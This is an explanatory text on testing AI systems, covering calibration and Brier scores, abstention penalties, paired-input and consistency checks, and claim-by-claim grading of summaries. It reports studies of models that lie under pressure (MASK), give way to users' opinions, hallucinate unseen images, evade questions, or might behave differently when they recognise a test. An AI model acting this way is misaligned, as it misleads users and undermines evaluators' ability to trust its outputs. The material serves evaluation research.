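If a system is right 80% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure, all its answers fall into one bin and its ECE is 0.95 − 0.80, or 0.15. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.1825. If it had always claimed to be 80% sure, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.16. The two Brier scores differ by 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. This is the earlier split of mean squared error into squared bias and variance, with 0.0225 as the squared bias from overclaiming and 0.16 as the variance from the unpredictability of the outcomes.

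A system that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check. Suppose a third system, also right 80% of the time, assigns 95% confidence to 700 of its 1,000 answers and gets 665 of those right, and assigns 45% to the other 300 and gets 135 right.

| System (each 80% accurate) | ECE | Brier score |
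|---|---|---|
| Always says 95% | 0.15 | 0.1825 |
| Always says 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 95% or 45%, correctly each time | 0 | 0.1075 |

The third system has a better Brier score than the second because it separates its safe answers from its doubtful ones, but the two have the same ECE. ECE also leaves out the sign of each gap, so a tester who suspects overconfidence should look at the signed differences as well. In small tests, ECE overstates the error. With 20 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated system that is right about 80% of the time would have an ECE of around 0.07 by chance.

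Averaging can also hide distortions in calibration. If a system reports 80% confidence for everyone, but is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in a test with equal numbers of each, even though it is underconfident for men and overconfident for women. Calibration therefore also needs to be checked by subgroup, with the same sample size requirements.

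### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

A tester who checks both error rates and calibration by group will often find that a system is fair by one measure and unfair by the other. This conflict is mathematical, so engineering cannot remove it.

Suppose a disease affects 300 of 1,000 people in Group 1 and 100 of 1,000 in Group 2. A system catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups, so the two groups have the same false-negative and false-positive rates.

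| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 47% |

If the system describes every flag as "77% likely", it is calibrated for Group 1 and badly overconfident for Group 2. In general, with sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate p (the share of the group that is ill), the share of flags that are right is

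sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

When s and f are the same in both groups and f is above zero, this share rises with p, so it can be the same in both groups only if their base rates are equal.

The developer could make flags equally reliable by flagging fewer healthy people in Group 2, about 23 instead of 90. Healthy people would then face a 10% risk of a false alarm in Group 1 and a 2.6% risk in Group 2. The developer could also leave the flags unchanged and tell people how likely a flag is to be correct, 77% in Group 1 and 47% in Group 2. That would be honest, but a flag would still mean different things for the two groups. If the base rates differ, only a system that made no errors could satisfy both standards.

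Calibration is more relevant than equal error rates for detecting an epistemic distortion, because it compares the system's output with what the evidence supports. Unequal error rates can still do more harm, for instance if a false alarm leads to surgery. The tester has to choose a standard before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always pick one that the system meets. The base rates also depend on the labels, which may miss illness in one group, as the radiologists' labels did for women.

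### The confidence that language models express

Testers can get a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, if they have access to them, or from an estimate in its written answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after the first stage of training, when it had only learned to predict text. Later training to make it a better assistant made them less well calibrated.

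Stated confidence, the kind users see, has generally performed poorly. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), asked 15 leading models for confidence estimates and scored them with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%, regardless of accuracy.

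According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Mason and Anand found that four families of open models tended to express more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. The chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one (the AUC) was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a user would have done better to trust the answers that sounded less sure. Confidence was highest on questions about invented but plausible syndromes and conference talks, and a test with fewer such questions might not show the same reversal. An internal measure, how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.757.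 But many commercial services don't give customers those probabilities, and this measure was also reversed for fabricated citations.

A stronger model on a harder task gave a more encouraging result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, so they helped predict which attempts would succeed. But AUC measures how well the probabilities rank the attempts, not how well calibrated they are. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, even if that made them far too low.

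### Abstention and the reward for guessing

A system can also express doubt by declining to answer, but ordinary accuracy scoring gives no credit for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argued that this scoring rule helps explain why language models keep making things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

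If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so over time they will tend to keep the versions that guess. The 2025 paper found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer of fair quality that contained a made-up fact.

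The proposed remedy is an old one from school examinations: take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points and an abstention earn 0. A system with probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

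L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula; the later version uses 3.)

OpenAI's research announcement *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much the scoring rule matters. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 points to the published percentages.

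| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model, but it answered about twice as many questions, and nearly all the extra answers were wrong. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, so o4-mini leads only if errors carry almost no penalty.

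Kalai and colleagues also tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. They used four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it every time.

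### Objections to penalty scoring, and results so far

At a penalty of 1 point, both models in the table score below zero, which is what a program would get by replying "I don't know" to everything. Training on such a rule can produce a model that does just that. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions with different rewards for abstaining. At the highest reward, 0.3 points, one of them abstained on every question. The other declined 41.0% and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also got fewer right. Because a reward that improves one model can make another abstain on everything, testers should always report the share of questions declined alongside the score.

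Someone also has to choose the penalty. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, whereas a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single value suits every use, and propose stating the scoring rule in each question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Testers can repeat the questions with different penalties and check that the model answers fewer as the penalty rises.

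*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, doesn't tell the products it tests how they will be scored. These products look up documents before answering, and the test deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Hiding the rule shows how cautious a product is by default, while stating it would show whether the model can adjust its caution. Few customers specify a penalty when they ask a question, so validation of a finished product needs to hide the rule and use a penalty that suits the intended use.

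Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the reference labels. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in an average of 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge. If each faulty question caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a system that knew everything would still score 93.5% on accuracy, but a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer would reduce its score to about 35%. A strict threshold therefore makes sense only on a test with very few labelling errors.

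The scoring also treats all errors alike and puts every response into one of three categories. A date that is wrong by a day counts as much as an invented court case, and a carefully hedged paragraph may not fit any category. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges this but argues that three categories are still better than two.

Benchmarks that separate wrong answers from abstentions now show large differences between models with the same knowledge. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. If a correct description earned one point and a hallucination lost one, Llama would score about +9 per 100 entities and Gemma about −20. Caution can also leave many questions unanswered. On the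 same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong answers in its headline score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A model that is right and wrong equally often therefore scores zero. Excessive caution was uncommon among the models tested. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

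According to a second-hand report on the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, later set a record of 57% accuracy on this benchmark, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, the model was wrong on roughly 38% of all questions, and its score after the penalty would be only about 19.

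## Controlled changes to the input

A tester could check whether the pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains by editing the drain out of an X-ray and comparing the outputs for the two versions. If nothing else in the image changed, removing the drain must have caused any difference.

This is a paired-input test, and it takes three forms:

- Change something irrelevant and expect the same answer. A loan decision shouldn't depend on the applicant's first name.
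- Change something relevant and expect a particular change in the answer. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, the urgency rating should go up.
- Ask logically linked questions and check that the answers fit together. The chances of rain and of no rain tomorrow must add up to 100%.

None of these tests requires a known correct answer. The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, only that both versions of the application deserve the same decision. The method is therefore useful when reference labels are missing, expensive or suspect. However, a broken rule shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one.

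### From software testing to language models

Programmers call a source of correct answers a "test oracle", and many programs don't have one. For example, we may not know the shortest route across a large road network. But if every road is two-way, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A, and a route planner that breaks this rule has a bug. In a 1998 report, which they put online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), Chen and colleagues proposed building tests from such rules. The tester starts from a test case that the program seems to have passed, uses the rule to construct a new one, and compares the outputs.

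*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied similar ideas to language software with a method and tool called CheckList. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises it, CheckList has "invariance" tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should change in a certain way. A third type uses simple examples to check one behaviour at a time. Using CheckList, a team responsible for a commercial program that classifies the mood of a text found new bugs in it, even though they had already tested it extensively. In a second study, people using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

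*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extended the approach to tasks where nobody can know the correct answer at the time of the test, such as forecasting. The paper describes its checks as a form of metamorphic testing.

### Counting the shifts

Suppose a tester puts 200 questions to a language model twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion added. In 30 pairs the answer moves towards the user's opinion, in 6 it moves away, and in 164 it stays the same. The net shift is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points.

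McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. It leaves out the 164 unchanged pairs, which carry no information about direction, and compares the other 36 with tosses of a fair coin. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 24² / 36 = 16

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 16 less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift is about 6 to 18 points.

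Pairing reduces the amount of data needed because each question serves as its own comparison. If the tester had asked 200 questions neutrally and a different 200 with an opinion, and about half the answers had agreed with the user, the margin of error would have been nearly 10 points either way instead of 6. Reducing it to 6 would have taken about three times as many questions.

If the 36 changes had split 18–18, the statistic would have been zero. The model would be unstable but not systematically distorted. Some instability is normal, since language models can answer the same question differently on two runs. Testers should therefore also run the unchanged question twice. When Fluri and colleagues did this with forecasting questions, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies between paraphrases.

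The repeat run is essential if the test includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, because chance can then only change answers from right to wrong. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any run would appear to give way to the user on 10% of these questions, even if the user's opinion had no effect on its answers.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

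In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested whether a patient's identity affects the medical advice that language models give. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the design and results.

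The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after correcting for the number of comparisons.

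Someone has to decide which details shouldn't matter, and in medicine that decision can be debatable. Homelessness may be a legitimate consideration, because a patient with nowhere to recover might need to stay in hospital. According to the summary, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences, and a sixfold gap would need strong justification. But the comparison can't establish the right rate, so the models may have recommended too many assessments for one group, too few for the others, or both.

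Rewording the facts of a case should not change a model's prediction. Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether there was a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", but only 7% of its "violation" predictions changed the other way. This imbalance is more than instability, because it means that rewording pushes the model mainly towards finding a violation.

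### Changing or removing the evidence

A system should also respond when the evidence changes. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

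| Model | Original questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.65%) | 57 of 68 (83.82%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.59%) | 54 of 68 (79.41%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (80.88%) | 29 of 68 (42.65%) |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions is close to the smallest that McNemar's test can detect in a sample of this size, but the other models' losses are far too large to attribute to chance.

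Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. The edited question is probably also harder, which may explain part of the loss. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, whereas in the original it only has to recognise the best one. The errors are worrying either way, because in each one the model chose a specific answer when all the specific answers were wrong. In the study's printed example, the original correct answer was "Reassurance".

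Testers can also remove the evidence completely. The model should then abstain, or do no better than chance if it has to pick an option. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 66.28% correctly with the image and 37.71% without it, while random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, which was the right response, but this reduced its accuracy to 3.4%, the lowest of any model in this condition.

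The researchers also replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20% without it, so its guesses without the image had apparently depended on the familiar options. In another 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which changed the correct answer but not the text. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so the drop may not be due entirely to a failure to use the image.

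In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out test couldn't reveal that the model relied on verbal clues, because its questions contained the same clues as the training questions.

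The models often described the missing images in detail, without expressing doubt. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Across all five kinds, it reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common findings. If a patient's image fails to upload, a model like this is more likely to raise a false alarm than to detect that the image is missing.

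### Logically linked questions

Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks on chess, where programs play far better than any human who might check their answers. With no pawns on the board and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet one of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, changed its evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In the examples they show, its estimate of a player's chances of winning changed by up to 69%.

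They then asked language models for forecasts and counted large violations of four rules:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall and world records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

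The last rule equates two ways of calculating the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three rules but only a little better on this one. Both models are old now, but the pattern suggests that harder checks will stay useful as models improve.

The first rule can also reveal the direction of an error. If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its opposite, its answers add up to 115% instead of 100%, so they are too high by 7.5 points on average. Averaged over many pairs, this figure measures how far the model leans towards "yes", without waiting for the outcomes. The tester has to keep the sign of each error, which the violation measure used by Fluri and colleagues drops.

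Another check assumed that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. Hardly anyone would dispute this, even if they disagree about who should get bail. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and made some of the criminal records worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail at first and granted it once the record was worse.

### Adding the user's opinion

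Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A user's opinion doesn't change the facts, so a test for sycophancy can add an opinion to a question and check whether the model's answer shifts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models by adding a user's incorrect opinion. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, at most 4.4% for any model.

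An agreement rate overstates sycophancy, because a model would sometimes have given the same wrong answer anyway. Comparing the model's answer with its answer to the neutral question corrects for this. *SWAY* (2026) instead compares how often a model expresses an opinion when nudged towards it and when nudged away from it, keeping the facts the same, and reports the ratio of the two rates on a logarithmic scale. If the rates are 80% and 8%, the ratio is 10 and the score is about 1. A model that expresses the opinion equally often either way scores 0. But a ratio can exaggerate small effects. Rates of 10% and 1% would also score about 1, although the difference is only 9 percentage points, not 72.

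The same comparison works for questions that have no agreed answer, because it checks a model's answers against each other. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each post independently and also replied to its author. For every model, the most common shift was from blaming the author in the independent judgement to clearing them in the reply. Two of the models shifted the other way at rates of 4.0% and 3.5%.

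Sometimes, though, a model should change its answer because the user has spotted a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates "regressive" sycophancy, a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, a change from wrong to right. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test for regressive sycophancy, but users couldn't correct its mistakes.

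Politeness causes a similar problem. *FIGS* (2026) notes that the early tests did not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A reply can sympathise with someone who is afraid of a vaccine and still correct what they have read about it. SycoDrift, the test introduced in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user's claim for validity so that the grader can tell justified agreement from sycophancy. The labels make the test fairer but remove some of the method's main advantage, because someone now has to know which claims are valid.

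### Separating honesty from accuracy

Instructions can pressure a model, just as users' opinions can. For example, a company might tell a model to write a press statement that a true figure would undermine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,500 cases that pressure a model to state a falsehood, and compares its statement in each case with what it says without that pressure.

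Researchers ask the model about a fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's "belief", a working definition that leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the human sense. A second language model reduces each reply to a definite position on the fact, and a program compares the positions. Comparing the belief with the truth measures accuracy, and comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief measures honesty.

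One of their cases concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The possible results include:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate and honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate, but a lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate, but honest |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Accurate and evasive |

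An ordinary accuracy test would use only the neutral question, so it would miss the lie in the second row. Published lie rates ranged from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Those rates describe models from early 2025. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of MASK on 12 models and reports high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A forum post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, cites a non-lying rate of 95% for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. The post also criticises the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies, because a model that avoided every awkward question would score 100%. Some of the improvement might therefore come from evasion, so anyone comparing models should also look at the share of honest answers.

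The labels for single cases are less reliable than the averages. The automated labels matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of another language model that had read the whole conversation. That model often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less serious for comparing models, MASK's original purpose, than for identifying individual lies. MASK also counts only false statements, so a model can mislead by leaving something out and still pass.

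### Consistent errors, missed variables and unnatural edits

A system can pass every paired-input test and still be wrong. If it gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10%, the two forecasts are consistent, even if such events happen only half the time. A model that misses the same disease in every version of a patient's record will also pass.

Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) scored forecasts against ten logical rules and compared the results with Brier scores based on what later happened. The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other rules gave little information. Adjusting the forecasts to satisfy particular rules did not make them more accurate or more consistent with the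 other rules.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a newer method that improved consistency and reduced the Brier score by about 9%, from 0.152 to between 0.137 and 0.139. Consistency and accuracy can therefore improve together, but Paleka and colleagues' result shows that they don't always. Once a developer has trained a model on a consistency rule, passing that rule is weak evidence that the model is accurate, so testers need to check it against other rules or real outcomes.

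The method also depends on the tester guessing what to vary. A tester who never changes the languages on a CV will not discover that a hiring system favours Spanish speakers. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the guessing in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model read 30 sample inputs and proposed features that might affect decisions on job, loan or university applications. Their program then created pairs of inputs with and without each feature, ran McNemar's test on up to 2,500 inputs, and applied a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of features. It kept only features that rarely appeared in the tested model's stated reasons for its decisions.

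The search found known influences such as gender and race, and some that earlier manual studies had not covered, including Spanish fluency and formal writing. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's explanations mentioned religion, so a person reading them would probably have missed the effect.

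Only 67% of the effects that the program flagged had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, despite the strict test, so the weaker ones need confirmation on new data. The model that proposes the features may also systematically miss some. Another option is to search for the inputs that cause the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues bred chess positions by repeatedly altering those that produced the largest inconsistencies, and found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions. Even so, they warn that a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

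An edited input may also be unnatural, and the system may then react to the oddity instead of the intended change. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applicants had a Hispanic name and belonged to a Hindu organisation, a possible but unusual combination. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholders such as "ABC Company" because a model might recognise from them that it was being tested and behave differently. How a tester removes evidence can also affect the result. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments, scores dropped markedly when the prompt told the model that there was no image and asked it to guess.

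Human review removes the worst edits, as the clinician's check did for Bedi and colleagues. Making the same change in several ways is a stronger safeguard, because different wordings are unlikely to be odd in the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through pronouns, first names or explicit descriptions, and GPT-4.1 favoured women by about three percentage points in each of three such versions. Testers can also add a control edit of similar length and oddity that carries no relevant information, such as a sentence about the applicant's favourite colour. If the control changes the decisions as much as the real edit does, religion or gender probably wasn't the cause.

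## Grading free-text answers against their sources

A paired-input test needs outputs that a program can compare, such as loan decisions or probabilities. A two-page summary of a drug trial is harder to compare. Even if every sentence is defensible, the summary can make the drug sound better than the trial showed by omitting a side effect, dropping the words "in adults under 50" or devoting most of its length to favorable results. To find such distortions, someone has to read the summary alongside its source and grade it by fixed rules.

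### Splitting an answer into claims

The grader first splits the answer into claims small enough to check separately. For each claim, they look for the passage in the source that supports it, then record any change in scope (the people, doses, places or times the claim covers) or certainty.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example involving dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's authors concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. A grader might code it like this:

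| Claim in the summary | What the authors' conclusion contains | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The drug controls blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes | It did so at two doses, compared with a placebo, over 26 weeks | Scope widened |
| The drug is safe | Nothing about safety | Unsupported, unless the results section covers it |
| (no claim) | No effect on body mass index | Omitted |

Checking the summary claim by claim would never find the omission in the last row, because the summary makes no claim about the missing point. Finding omissions takes a separate pass that starts from the source. Before reading the summary, the grader lists the points in the source that a reader would need, then checks which of them appear in the summary.

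The second pass can also measure slant. Suppose the sources for a set of summaries contain 80 key points about benefits and 40 about harms, and the summaries include 70 of the points about benefits and 10 of those about harms. The summaries have kept 88% of the benefits and 25% of the harms, even though every claim in them may be true.

The share of supported claims can also be misleading. An answer with two false claims out of ten is 80% supported. If it also included ten true but trivial claims, it would be 90% supported but still contain the same two false claims. Graders should report the number of unsupported claims per answer as well as the share.

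### Measuring agreement between raters

Deciding whether a summary is "too broad" takes judgement, so at least two people should grade the same texts independently, without knowing which system (or person) wrote them. Their raw rate of agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who graded at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

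Suppose two raters grade 100 summaries. Both mark 20 as too broad and both pass 65. The first rater alone marks another 10 as too broad, and the second alone marks another 5, so they agree on 85%. The first marked 30% of the summaries as too broad and the second marked 25%. By chance, they would both mark 0.30 × 0.25 of the summaries and both pass 0.70 × 0.75, for an expected agreement of 60%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

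Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. If two raters each object to only 5% of summaries, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.16.

As with reference labels, raters who agree closely can still agree on the wrong grade.

### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee applied this kind of coding to 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

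The researchers looked for three signs that a conclusion had become broader. The first is a statement about a whole category instead of the people studied, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a change from the past tense to the present, as when "did not result in" becomes "does not increase". The third is advice that the original authors did not give. A text with at least one of these signs counted as "generalised". Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, which is high for judgements about wording.

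Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts were generalised for the six models that received both a plain summary request and one that told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
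| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Five of the six models produced generalised summaries more often when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this. The request may also have produced longer summaries, which could account for some of the increase. One broad sentence is enough for a summary to count as "generalised", so longer summaries have more chances to qualify, and the analysis did not adjust for length. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

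Comparing each original with the model's version shows the direction of the changes more clearly. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 8. Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, a difference that looks like chance. The paper reports no significant difference from the originals for any Claude model, but this is doubtful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by the paper's own counts broadened 22 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 2. McNemar's test on those counts gives a statistic of 16.7, far too high to attribute to chance.

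The paper also concludes that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of LLaMA, which the researchers ran with the same request and randomness setting. The older version produced 51 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts, and the newer one produced 89. Claude's count rose from 19 in version 2 to 40 in version 3.7. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the newest models tested, produced 41, fewer than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the trend may not have continued.

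For the 100 full articles, the human benchmark was the summaries that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow faster than percentages. For LLaMA 3.3, an increase from 20% to 89% multiplies the percentage by about 4.5 but the odds by 32.

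The figure of 4.85 also pools very different models. Compared with the same expert summaries, the odds were about 2 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo at one setting and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, so they may have set a higher standard than a university press office would.

The coding measures faithfulness to the source, so a summary passes if it repeats an unjustified claim from the abstract. The yes-or-no code also loses information when the source itself is broad. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so the code could detect a change for the worse in only the other 12.

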